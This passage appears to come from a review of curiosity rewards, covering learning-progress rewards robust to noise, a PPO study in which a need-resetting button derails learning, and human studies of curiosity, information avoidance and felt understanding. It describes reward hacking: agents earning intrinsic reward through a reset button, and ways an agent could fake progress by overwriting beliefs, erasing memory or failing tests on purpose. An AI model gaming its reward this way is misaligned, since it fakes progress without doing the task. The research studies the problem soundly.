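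The agent updates both networks at regular intervals. The second network learns from a queue of recent errors, and the agent earns no curiosity reward until the queue is full. Hou and colleagues considered keeping the old network and running it on each new observation, but that could give a negative reward even when the agent had gained information. Estimating the average error avoids this problem in their proof.

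They also prove, for an idealised learner with a simple kind of noise, that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that a larger reward means a larger gain. An agent could in principle earn much more reward than its information gain justifies, which is what an exploit would require.

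In the simplest test, one handwritten digit was always followed by the same image and another by a random one. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. With a competing method that tries to subtract unavoidable noise, this took about 400 steps, and the random images earned more reward in the meantime. With a third method, which rewards observations unlike those in memory, the random images earned more reward throughout.

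Hou and colleagues then used a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall showed random pixels, and in another, choosing to stand still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The new method explored the most in both, averaging 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, the competing memory-based method explored slightly more, with 1,276 places against about 1,269 for the new method.

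The drawback of resisting noise was clearer in a version of Mountain Car with an extra control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of positions and speeds that each agent reached, averaged over five runs.

| Curiosity reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
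| Distance from remembered observations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Three of these rewards beat the new method without noise, and the prediction-error reward's score fell the most when noise was available. The new method's lead with noise is uncertain because its score had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points between runs. In Atari games where standing still produced a random photograph, the new method lost only 3.9% of its score in *Space Invaders*, while the method that did best in the ordinary version of that game lost its entire score.

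All of this noise reached the agent through its observations. The agent couldn't erase what its predictor had learned, edit the queue of past errors or interfere with the network that estimated them. The results are good evidence that rewarding progress protects an agent from noise that is easy to find, but they don't show what the agent would do if it could easily change the measurement.

### A button that relieves every need

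Metoyer gave agents exactly that, using a reward based on needs instead of predictions. The agent has three needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. A view the agent has not yet seen in the current game reduces the first need by 0.1, and picking up a key or opening a door satisfies the corresponding need completely. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, and

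reward = drive before the step − drive after the step

At the start, the drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. If we ignore the growth of the needs, picking up a key earns 0.25, opening a door earns 0.25, and seeing five new views earns 0.25 in total. Some agents also had a reset action that set all three needs to zero, which earns the full 0.75 in one step if taken first.

Pressing it again earns the agent very little. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, and the drive is then 0.03. The agent loses 0.03 in reward as the needs grow, and a second press only restores that amount. Because the rewards telescope, no policy can earn more than 0.75 from the needs in one game.

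In the main task, called DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Finishing in 20 steps earned a task reward of about 0.97. An agent that pressed the button once or twice and then finished could earn almost twice the 0.75 maximum for an agent that never finished. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that the best solution of this kind earned at least 1.46 after discounting in every one. In a simplified version of the task, the ideal agent gained only 0.012 or 0.048 from having the button, depending on how fast its needs grew.

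The trained agents did much worse than this. Each row of the table covers 20 training runs with the button and 20 without it. "Normalization" is a common adjustment that rescales the learning signals within each small batch of experience to a standard size.

| Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Runs solved without the button | Runs solved with it | Share of steps spent pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
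| 1/160 | on | 20 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | off | 20 | 0 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | on | 11 | 1 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | off | 20 | 0 | 18.9% |
| Total of 80 | | 71 | 2 | |

In a second task, with a different arrangement of keys and doors, agents solved all 20 runs without the button and none with it.

These agents behaved close to randomly and did not concentrate on pressing the button. With seven actions available, a completely random agent would press the button on 14.3% of its steps, and the agents whose needs grew slowly pressed it less often than that. Entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings, out of a possible 1.95. The agents usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of games, and most games ran nearly to the time limit.

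All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal by chance at some point, typically quite early in training. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had begun to learn how to get there, so the agents had not learned the task and then abandoned it for the button. Metoyer calls the failure wireheading, but concludes that it is safer to say PPO failed to learn the task and its policy stayed diffuse.

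His explanation, which he has not tested, is that even a random agent keeps its needs low, because it would press the button about 91 times in a full-length game. The trained agents, which were almost random, collected 93–96% of the 0.75 available from their needs. They could gain little more except by reaching the goal, which they rarely did, and the frequent small rewards for pressing the button may have obscured the learning signal from the goal.

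Agents solved the task again when each button press carried a large enough penalty. Metoyer tested this only with slow-growing needs and normalization on. Agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 per press and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1, although they learned more slowly than agents with no button. At 0.1, the penalty for a random agent's 91 presses would total 9.1, about twelve times the most it could earn from its needs, so agents could no longer do well by acting randomly. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too small and that agents would solve the task in only about 3 runs.

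In the same configuration, agents with no reward for needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Agents with that reward solved it in all 20, but when they also had the reset button, they solved it in only 1. An intrinsic reward that helps an agent learn can therefore make it perform worse than it would with no such reward, once the agent has an easy way to earn it.

When needs grew quickly, some agents without the button got stuck in another way, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. At a growth rate of 1/30, 18 of 20 agents did this, compared with none at 1/160. Each pickup relieved one need, but the other two stayed close to their maximum. At a still faster growth rate, agents with this habit earned less than −1.2 per game. Metoyer suspected that agents fell into the loop because they had not yet found the goal, but when he started agents in the room with the goal early in training,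 10 of 20 still ended up in the loop, about as many as before. The habit did not persist in the second task.

The study is a single-author preprint that tests only one learning algorithm, PPO, on two small grid worlds. Metoyer did not try different sizes of the bonus PPO gets for keeping its choices varied, and that bonus may matter a great deal when the failure is a policy that stays almost random. The program also failed to detect doors opening during the first game in each training environment, and he doesn't know how much that affected the results. He recorded his predictions before each main round of experiments and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. That makes selective reporting less likely, although nobody else verified when he recorded the predictions.

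### From satisfied needs to satisfied curiosity

Only the need to explore resembles a curiosity reward, and it was a weak one. In tests without the reset button, agents with only this need solved 11 of 20 runs when it grew very slowly and none when it grew faster. Agents with an ordinary novelty bonus solved 17. Most of the full reward's benefit came from rewarding agents for keys and doors, which Metoyer had chosen because they were steps towards the goal.

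Pressing the reset button also didn't erase anything the agent had learned. Views it had already seen still counted as seen, so it couldn't earn the reward for discovering them again. The button overwrote a number that was supposed to reflect the agent's situation, much as an agent might overwrite its uncertainty about a switch without looking at the switch.

Metoyer says he did not test a novelty reward with a resettable memory. The novelty bonus he did use gives 0.001 for a new view and less for a repeated one. If an agent could clear its memory at any time, it would earn at most 0.64 from this bonus in a 640-step game, compared with about 0.97 for finishing the task in 20 steps. Finishing the task would therefore remain the best policy even with unlimited forgetting, as long as the weight on curiosity was small enough. But finishing was also the best policy for the agents with the reset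 button, and almost none of them learned it.

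## Whether human curiosity follows the same signals

Schmidhuber thought compression progress explained why people enjoy science, music and jokes, but his evidence was anecdotal. Psychologists have since tested whether several of the machine rewards describe human curiosity. They let participants choose what to explore, then calculate how novel each option was, how often the participant was wrong about it, and how fast the participant was improving. When correct guesses earned nothing, both novelty and learning progress predicted choices, but novelty did so more reliably.

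Learning progress is hard to isolate because it usually comes with novelty and moderate difficulty. People improve fastest at things they have just started, and they can't improve much at anything very easy or impossible. Someone who liked new or moderately difficult activities would therefore seem to be seeking progress, even if she never noticed whether she was improving.

### Four families of monsters

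Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, recruited 400 people online and paid each a dollar however well they did. On each turn, participants chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether they were right. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, they had 250 turns in which they could choose any family they liked.

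In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, and that feature determined the food. For example, a monster with a big flame might like fries, while one with a small flame might like salad. In the second family, another feature also varied but didn't affect the food. In the third, the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the program picked the food at random, so nobody could learn to predict it. This last family helps show whether people seek difficulty or progress, since a person who likes hard tasks should stay with it and a person who follows progress should give it up.

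Ten and colleagues told about half the participants to learn as much as they could about all four families and said there would be a test. They gave the others no goal. After they dropped 18 people who kept giving the same answer, 382 remained. The table shows how each group divided its free turns.

| Family | No goal (186 people) | Told to learn (196 people) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33.0% | 20.6% |
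| Two features, one irrelevant | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Two features combined | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

Neither group behaved much like the robot with three toys, which never went back to the toy that moved at random. The people who were trying to learn spent the most time on the family that had no rule to learn. Their choice was partly understandable, because a score near 50% could mean either that the rule was hard to find or that there was no rule.

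Progress could still have influenced their choices from one turn to the next. To find out, Ten and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's choices:

value of a family = w₁ × share of recent guesses correct + w₂ × recent progress

"Recent" means the last 15 guesses on that family. Progress is the absolute difference between the share correct in the first ten of those guesses and the share correct in the last nine, so four guesses count in both. Someone who got 5 of the first ten right and 7 of the last nine has a progress score of 0.28. In the model, people are more likely to choose a family with a higher value, and the two weights are fitted to each person's choices.

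Ten and colleagues compared models using a score that penalises bad predictions and extra weights, so lower is better. A model that chooses at random scores 693, and the formula with both terms averaged 492. This formula beat the single-term versions for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others. On average, it scored about 22 points lower than a person's next-best model.

This is good evidence that changes in performance help to predict choices, even in a model that already includes the level of performance. It is weaker evidence that people *like* progress. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in the group without a goal and 0.06 in the other group. The standard deviation was about 0.64 in both, so many people must have had negative weights, which means they tended to choose families on which their performance was steady.

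Noise also distorts the progress score. A person who guesses on the random family will do better in one part of the 15 guesses than in the other by luck alone. Because the formula takes the absolute value, these differences don't cancel, and they average about 0.14. A family she has mastered scores zero, so by this measure the random family is more interesting.

Ten and colleagues compared participants whose choices depended mostly on progress with participants who mostly sought a low success rate. The progress-followers spent less time on the random family, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the others. But they sorted participants by the choices they had made, so the comparison can't establish that attending to progress caused the better learning.

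The weights on success and progress remained important when the model included a term for how familiar each family was, so novelty alone did not explain the results. The preferred model omits that term because familiarity in this game depends only on a person's past choices, so using it to explain the person's choices is circular.

### When people leave and where they go next

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) studied the decision to stop an activity separately from the decision about what to do instead. Fifty-five students played a game of hide-and-seek in which three cartoon characters hid behind a long hedge. Players chose a character and clicked where they thought it would reappear, and they could switch characters at any time. They got course credit for taking part, but no reward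 for correct guesses and no advice on how to find the characters.

Each character hid at varying distances from a central spot, which sometimes jumped. One character's hiding places were widely scattered, but its central spot rarely moved. Another's were tightly clustered, but its spot moved often. The third was in between. A large error could therefore come from scatter, which practice could not remove, or from a jump, after which the player could learn the new spot.

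Poli and colleagues measured progress as the fall in error from one guess to the next. An increase of one standard deviation in progress multiplied the odds of leaving by 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.96). This effect is small, since a player who would otherwise have left on 10% of turns would leave on about 8.9%. Novelty had no clear effect on leaving.

Novelty mattered much more when players chose where to go next. For this decision, Poli and colleagues used expected progress, the latest error on a character minus the error the player should expect next time. If two characters were otherwise equally attractive, a one-standard-deviation advantage in novelty would raise the chance of choosing one of them from 50% to about 71%. The same advantage in expected progress would raise it to 56%. The preference for novelty weakened as the game went on.

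These measures don't rule out other explanations. Progress is high when the latest guess was close, so a player who stayed because she enjoyed a near-hit would appear to be following progress. The analysis of leaving didn't include the size of the latest error as a separate variable, which would have helped distinguish the two motives. Expected progress is high when the last guess on a character was worse than usual, so a player who went back to make up for it would also appear to be looking for a chance to learn.

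An earlier experiment, which Poli and colleagues describe, found no effect of progress. In 2014, Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb offered adults 64 games and asked them how much they had improved and how much they expected to improve. The answers didn't predict which game people chose next. People generally moved from easier games to harder ones and preferred games they hadn't tried. Poli and colleagues suspect that people are poor at reporting their own progress. If so, a signal of progress may guide people who can't describe it, but it is hard to say that they consciously seek it.

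### The same game with four-year-olds

Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, had 102 children play hide-and-seek on a large touchscreen in the laboratory. They analysed data from 87 and excluded the rest, mainly for not having played enough with all three characters. This time the analysis included the size of the errors, so it could test whether learning progress predicted choices beyond what difficulty could explain.

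The table gives the odds ratios for choosing the next character. A ratio above 1 means players preferred characters with more of the quantity, and an interval that includes 1 means the effect is unclear.

| Difference between the characters | Students | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.39 (1.81–3.19) | 1.34 (1.16–1.58) |
| Expected progress | 1.27 (1.07–1.51) | 1.42 (1.02–1.99) |
| Expected error | not included | 0.81 (0.56–1.15) |

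The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the two analyses used different sets of variables. In the children, expected progress had about as large an effect as novelty, but its interval only just excludes 1. A model based on expected progress and error also fitted slightly better than one based on the latest progress and error.

The children played for only about four minutes, made 28 guesses on average, and didn't improve as a group. Much of what the model counted as progress must therefore have been ordinary variation from one guess to the next, so it is unclear what the preference for expected progress means here.

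The decision to leave depended on how well the child was doing. Children who improved over the game were less likely to leave a character after making progress, as the theory predicts. The sign of the coefficient indicates that children who did badly were more likely to leave after making progress, but the paper describes this result inconsistently. These children also tended to stay with familiar characters, which Poli and colleagues suggest may be because they felt in control in familiar situations. The researchers did not preregister the analyses, which weakens the evidence for a result that appears only after dividing children by performance.

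### Fifty pictures in random order

A person who follows information gain or learning progress should lose interest in noise. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), using a task close to the noisy television. Participants moved through a network of pictures by clicking one of three disks under each picture. Six pictures led step by step to a prize, and wrong turns led to traps. At the fourth picture, one disk led into a region of 50 other pictures. There, two of the disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led straight back to the path.

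The participants had to reach a prize five times. They knew there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the network almost always led each person to the same one. After the first round, people who had reached the 2-franc prize had good reason to look for a better one, while those who had reached the 4-franc prize had nothing more to gain by searching.

People spent more time among the random pictures when the prize they had found was worth less. The 2-franc group searched for as long in the last round as in the second, although they could have learned by then that the region led nowhere. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept going back. They probably weren't lost, because 30 of the 57 people in the analysis could later draw the whole path to the prize from memory.

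Modirshanechi and colleagues compared these people with simulated agents that sought novelty, surprise or information gain. Agents that sought information gain visited the random region less once they had learned how it worked. Agents that sought novelty best reproduced people's continued visits. The comparison did not include agents that sought learning progress, but they should also have visited the region less over time.

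The prize money makes this result harder to interpret, because the 2-franc group knew that better prizes existed and an unexplored region was a sensible place to look for them. The 4-franc group is better evidence that people are attracted to novelty for its own sake, but it had only 17 people, and not all of them kept exploring.

Novelty may also be more useful than learning in the same sort of search. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) describes another task in which people had to find a reward without knowing the way. Novelty-seeking explained their behaviour better than random exploration or a preference for uncertain outcomes did. A novelty-seeker goes to rarely visited places even if she knows exactly how to get there, which helps when the reward must be somewhere she hasn't looked. The paper suggests that seeking uncertainty might work better for people asked to draw an accurate map.

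In Ten and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to learn turned a mild preference for easy families into a mild preference for hard ones. The average weight on a high success rate was 0.26 in the group without a goal and −0.23 in the group told to learn. The instruction made almost no difference to the weight on progress.

### Different people at different times

Averaging across people can hide differences in why they explore. Poli, Koolen and colleagues (2024), in *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 70 students a longer version of the hiding game, with four animals in each of three settings. The students and some of their parents also filled in a questionnaire about the students' autistic traits. The main analysis used the part on insistence on sameness, which covers repetitive behaviour and specialised interests.

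Students whose parents gave them low scores tended to leave an animal early on if they were making little progress, and after longer play if they expected to make large errors. Students with high scores were more persistent at first, whatever their progress, and only later began to leave because of low progress. They also improved more on the learnable patterns.

All the students preferred novel animals when they switched. Expected progress attracted only those who rated themselves high on insistence on sameness. Those who rated themselves low preferred animals on which they expected small errors, and the estimated effect of expected progress on their choices was slightly negative but not statistically significant. These groups had only 26 and 31 people, and the parents' ratings gave no significant result for this decision. Even so, the study gives reason not to treat one formula as the human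 curiosity reward, because two people may follow different signals and one person may change signals while playing with the same animal.

### Curiosity and effort

In all these experiments, researchers inferred curiosity from what people chose. Liquin (2026), in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, also asked people how curious they felt. In three preregistered experiments, 419 people saw trivia questions, such as which planet is the hottest, and learned how much work it would take to see the answer.

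In the first experiment, participants had to press a key either 15 or 60 times. In the second, they uncovered the answer letter by letter, again with 15 or 60 presses in total, and rated their curiosity after the first letter. In the third, they had nine seconds to find a word hidden in a small or large grid of letters, and saw the answer only if they succeeded. They solved 95% of the small puzzles they attempted and 42% of the large ones. In the last two experiments, half the participants could skip the remaining work and go on to the next question.

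The curiosity ratings in the table (from 1 to 7) come from people who couldn't skip, and the last two columns come from people who could.

| Task | Curiosity, less effort | Curiosity, more effort | Answers pursued out of 10, less effort | Answers pursued out of 10, more effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses | 3.53 | 3.56 | – | – |
| Key presses for each letter | 4.36 | 4.20 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Word puzzle | 4.18 | 4.17 | 9.1 | 8.0 |

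People were less willing to pursue an answer that took more effort, but they didn't feel less curious about it. The one exception was in the second experiment, where effort slightly lowered the curiosity of people who were already nearly sure of the answer.

The large puzzles cut people's chance of learning the answer by more than half but didn't change their curiosity. This counts against the idea that felt curiosity is a forecast of how much a person will actually learn. Liquin tentatively suggests that curiosity responds to an idealised picture of learning, in which the person assumes she will succeed.

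The finding is easier to reconcile with curiosity as a reward. An artificial agent's curiosity bonus for seeing a new room also doesn't depend on how far away the room is. Distance matters only when the agent plans, because discounting and step penalties reduce the value of the trip. People may likewise estimate how good it would be to know something separately from how much time and effort it would take to find out, then combine the two estimates when they act.

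The experiments provide less evidence about learning progress in particular. People learn a trivia answer all at once rather than gradually, and the effort of pressing a key has nothing to do with the question. In ordinary study, effort often means that the material is hard and progress will be slow, and Liquin thinks it might well affect curiosity there. She also points out that people may not be able to judge their own curiosity accurately, so the ratings could have missed a real change.

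### How the brain values information

Brain studies give some support to the idea that people treat information as a reward. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008) reports an experiment in which people chose among familiar and unfamiliar options to earn rewards. The model that best fitted their choices gave unfamiliar options a higher starting value, much like the novelty bonus in machine learning. This bonus correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that also responds to ordinary rewards. The response was stronger in people who scored higher on a measure of novelty-seeking.

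People will also accept discomfort to get information. Liquin cites experiments in which curious participants accepted a risk of electric shocks to find something out. In one of these, by Lau and colleagues, decisions to satisfy curiosity and decisions to satisfy hunger involved shared activity in the striatum.

This evidence concerns novelty and the wish for an answer. Poli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was still unknown whether learning progress activates reward circuits in a similar way. If it does, that would suggest that people value progress when they choose, but not that they plan their activities to collect as much of it as possible.

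### What the formulas leave out

The artificial rewards don't depend on what the knowledge is about, unless a designer adds weights as Looks proposed. People are more selective about what they want to know. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that people build models of the world in order to act in it, and that rough models are often good enough. If a vase breaks, its owner wants to know that the cat knocked it off the shelf. A physicist's account of how the cracks spread would contain far more information, but it wouldn't help the owner protect the next vase. Lange and Kording also list understanding as something people value for its own sake, so usefulness can't be the whole explanation.

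The experiments on progress can't measure this preference, because they use facts nobody cares about. A monster's taste in food is equally unimportant in all four families. This isolates the effect of progress, but probably also makes progress look more important than it would be for someone choosing between a language course and a leaflet about her mother's illness.

People also tire of exploring. In the study of autistic traits, 44 of the 70 students said they had become bored by the end of the second of the three settings. Poli and colleagues discarded what these students did afterwards because they wanted to study intrinsically motivated exploration. This was reasonable, but it means the results describe people only while they were interested. By contrast, nothing in the formulas makes an artificial agent tire of exploring in general.

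Other needs compete with curiosity. Participants in Ten and colleagues' study earned the same dollar whatever they did, so those without a goal may have favoured the easiest family because it took the least thought. In Liquin's third experiment, people who could skip the word puzzle still attempted it 57% of the time when they gave a question the lowest curiosity rating. She thinks they enjoyed the puzzles. A researcher who saw only their choices would have concluded that they were curious about the answers.

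### A reward to maximise or one cue among several

These experiments use models to test whether the progress a person has just made, or can expect on the next turn, predicts her next choice. It does, but it is usually a modest influence alongside novelty, success rate and habit, and for some people it has no effect or the opposite effect. None of the models covers longer-term planning, so they don't show whether people maximise their total learning progress, which could mean giving up an activity now to make more progress later.

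The results fit better with the idea that people use progress as a cue for where to direct their attention, which is also its role in *MAGELLAN* and the *Minecraft* study. A person who uses progress this way has no reason to produce it artificially, because that would misdirect their attention.

Nobody has tested this directly by giving people an easy way to fake progress, although the monster game contains one. A player who had mastered a family could deliberately guess wrong nine times to score 0.6 on Ten and colleagues' absolute measure, then guess right nine times to score another 0.6. She would learn nothing, and it is hard to imagine that she would feel she had. If people did play like this, it would be strong evidence that they maximise something close to the formula. If they didn't, the formula would be a poor description of what people want, even though it might still describe what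 guides honest learners well.

Chartouny and colleagues call for experiments that distinguish between the existing definitions of progress. The studies here used at least two. Ten and colleagues measured progress as the absolute change over 15 guesses, while Poli and colleagues used the signed change from one guess to the next, so evidence for one measure does not necessarily support the other.

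## How people manage their own knowledge and their feeling of understanding

People interfere with their own knowledge, although no experiment has yet shown them faking progress in a guessing game. They put off medical tests, look away from bad news and forget things they are ashamed of. Usually they want to keep a pleasant belief or escape a painful one, and a reward for information gain or learning progress gives an agent no such motive. People can also feel that they have understood something when they haven't. This is closer to the failures of artificial curiosity, because in both cases there is a signal of learning when no learning has happened.

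### Choosing not to know

Economists usually value information by the decisions it improves. On this view, a person has no reason to refuse free information, even if it is useless, unless ignorance gives her a strategic advantage. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, review evidence that people often refuse it anyway. They count a case as avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would avoid it even if it were free, since someone who skips an expensive test may just be saving money.

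An experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff measured whether people would give up money to avoid information. They offered participants tests for two incurable forms of the herpes virus. To avoid learning their result for the first form, 5% gave up $10. For the second, which is sexually transmitted and which most participants considered more serious, 16% did. Everyone who avoided the first result also avoided the second. An agent rewarded for information gain would have chosen to learn both results.

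Investors show the same preference outside the laboratory. They log in to their retirement accounts more often when the stock market has risen than when it has fallen. They might have practical reasons for this, such as deciding what they can afford. But after a rise, they are also more likely to log in several times over the same weekend, when the market is closed and the balance can't change. It is harder to find a practical reason for these repeat logins. They have zero information gain, so the investors seem to be enjoying a belief they already hold.

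Golman and colleagues describe several other ways to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Many of them resemble an agent's routes of self-manipulation:

| Where the interference happens | What an agent might do | What people did in the studies reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Cover its camera | Of people at high risk of HIV who took a test, 18% never went back for the result, and 23% of those said they were afraid of it |
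| Beliefs | Overwrite a probability | People raised their estimate of their own intelligence or looks after a good hint, but did not lower it comparably after a bad one |
| Memory | Erase a record | People who had cheated on a task remembered less of a moral code, even when they were paid to remember it |
| Measurement | Fail a test on purpose | People who had been praised for their answers to unsolvable questions more often chose a drug that would impair them on the next test |

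The pupil failed her September test to exaggerate her later progress. The people who chose the drug used a similar method, but they seem to have wanted a score that would reveal nothing, since they could blame a bad result on the drug.

### Beliefs with a value of their own

Economic models can allow for this behaviour if a person's utility depends on her beliefs as well as what happens to her. In a 2001 model by Caplin and Leahy, utility includes feelings about the future, such as anxiety. Kőszegi's 2003 model applies a similar idea to patients, who lose utility when they stop believing they are healthy. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) go further and let people choose optimistic beliefs, which feel good now but may lead to greater disappointment later.

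Suppose a woman's peace of mind equals the square root of the probability she gives to being healthy. If that probability is 64%, her peace of mind is 0.8. A perfectly accurate test would raise it to 1 with probability 0.64 and lower it to 0 with probability 0.36, so her expected peace of mind after the test is 0.64, which is 0.16 lower, although the test can't make her ill. If she can get treatment only after a diagnosis, the test is worth taking when treatment would benefit her by more than 0.16 / 0.36, or about 0.44, if she is ill.

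The result depends on the shape of the curve. The square root rises steeply and then flattens, so a fall from 64% lowers it more than an equally likely rise of the same size would raise it. The reward for certainty that Araya-López and colleagues used for robots curves the other way. With two possible states, it gives an agent about 0.06 at a belief of 64% and 1 after either test result. The robot would take the test whatever it expected to find, because its reward doesn't depend on which answer is true.

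People say they are more willing to take a genetic test when the disease can be treated. Yaniv, Benador and Sagi asked people whether they would take various genetic tests. Between 33% and 47% were willing when no treatment existed, compared with between 80% and 93% when one did.

The simple models have two problems. A curve like the square root implies that people should avoid all information that has no practical use, yet Eliaz and Schotter found that people would pay for information that could not change their decision. Golman and colleagues suggest that this may reflect curiosity, which can outweigh how unpleasant people expect an answer to be. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that in models based on anticipation, a person's dislike of information does not depend on how bad she already expects the news to be. In one study, however, women with worsening symptoms of breast cancer waited longer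 to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing.

A model by Golman and Loewenstein addresses this by adding attention. News draws attention to a belief, and the belief then has more effect on how a person feels. An investor who already suspects a loss can therefore feel worse after confirming it, even if the loss is no larger than she expected.

Brunnermeier and Parker's model is the closest of these to an agent that writes "100% up" into its memory without looking at the switch. Golman and colleagues cite a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Many had not taken the test for it, although the result would have helped them decide, for example, whether to have children. These untested people tended to be optimistic about their chances. Their life decisions were indistinguishable from those of people who knew they did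 not carry the disease, and very different from those of people who knew they did. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that they chose to be optimistic. They may have found it easier to live normally than to plan for an illness they might not have.

### Explaining how a zip works

People who judge their own understanding are in much the same position as the language models that graded their own summaries, because they produce both the work and the grade. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how accurate such self-ratings are. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, flush toilets and locks. Participants then explained in writing, in detail, how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again.

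People's ratings of how well they understood devices fell after they tried to explain how the devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell less for the plots of films and for everyday procedures, so the illusion was not just general overconfidence. A person who can see a zip and use it every day may mistake that familiarity for knowledge of how it works.

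Writing an explanation is a demanding test, however. Keil and Wilson (2000), in *Explanation and Cognition*, noted that people can hear a complex explanation, feel sure they know how something works and still be unable to repeat the explanation, though they may easily recognise the right one among several similar ones. Someone who fails to explain how a lock works may therefore understand more than her attempt suggests, and ratings could fall partly because people adopt a stricter idea of what counts as understanding. The comparison with film plots doesn't fully rule this out, because people generally find it easier to tell a story with many steps than to explain a mechanism.

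### Insight borrowed from an anagram

In the study of devices, people already had a sense of understanding before the experiment began. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) instead produced a feeling of insight and attached it to a claim. Participants read statements with one scrambled word, solved the anagram, and then rated how true the completed statement was. Indiana Public Media's *How eureka moments can warp our judgement* gives the example "ithlium is the lightest of all metals".

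In a preregistered experiment with 300 people, statements seemed truer when participants had solved an anagram in them, even if the statements were false. The effect was larger, at about 0.63 standard deviations, when participants reported an "aha" moment. Someone who unscrambles "lithium" in a statement about the weight of metals has discovered the word, but has no new evidence that the statement is true.

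Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, then used claims about how the world works, which have no agreed answer. According to Warren (2022), in *Aha! moments give a "ring of truth" to completely unrelated statements*, participants read 15 statements, and half of the participants had 15 seconds to unscramble the last word of each. Across 3,000 participants, including those in a direct replication, people who attempted the anagrams rated the statements as truer on average. Ratings were higher when they solved the anagram, and highest when they solved it with an "aha".

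The experimenters decided who saw anagrams, so the difference between the two groups is good evidence that the puzzles raised belief. The comparisons based on who solved a puzzle or felt an "aha" are weaker evidence, because the experimenters could not control either. A person who already agrees with a statement may guess its last word more easily, so her agreement may help cause the insight rather than result from it.

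A second experiment, with 1,564 people, varied whether the "aha" came at the same time as the statement. The "aha" raised belief only when the two coincided, and according to the abstract, they must coincide for the effect to occur. But the difference in the effect between the two timings was not statistically significant, so the timing requirement is less certain than the basic effect. Laukkonen also said in a PsyPost interview (*New psychology research shows that aha moments can increase the perceived veracity*, 2022) that nobody yet knows how often the effect occurs outside the laboratory.

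Insight can also accompany a wrong answer to the puzzle itself. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues first showed people related words, then gave them anagrams that resembled another word on the same theme but spelled a different one. For example, someone who has just read "deck", "anchor" and "harbour" might see the jumbled letters of "tailor" and feel sure that they spell "sailor". Two experiments with 300 people in total reliably produced false insights, although these insights felt weaker than true ones. In *The illusion of insight* (2023), Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues found that detailed warnings made false insights less common but did not prevent them.

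The feeling is still useful. *Insight with stumpers* (Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2022) cites several studies in which people were more often right when a solution came to them by insight than when they worked it out step by step. If the feeling were usually wrong, people would learn to ignore it, and it would be a poor tool for deceiving them.

### Clarity as a signal to stop

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that others can exploit people's feeling of understanding on a large scale. He reasons that nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need a quick way to judge when they have thought enough. They treat confusion as a sign to continue and a feeling of clarity as a sign that they can stop. That feeling must be separable from real understanding, because checking for full understanding would require the long investigation that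 the shortcut is meant to avoid. Anyone who can produce the feeling in others can therefore get them to stop investigating an idea before they find its flaws.

A person who understands a subject can sort new cases, connect facts, produce explanations and pass them on. A manipulator can imitate understanding by designing a system of ideas that makes all of this easy. The system will feel clear whether or not it is true, and the manipulator has an advantage over an honest theorist, whose ideas must also fit the facts.

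Nguyen applies this to conspiracy theories. If a broadcaster tells his audience that a corrupt press will accuse him of lying, each accusation seems to confirm what he said. Each one also gives his listeners another event they can explain at once, which makes the theory feel even clearer. His other case is the use of simple scores for complicated values. At a university where he once worked, students' test results fed automatically into scores for the department and then the whole university, so he could easily produce evidence of successful teaching. Such systems have legitimate administrative uses, but a student may start to treat her grade average as the measure of her education.

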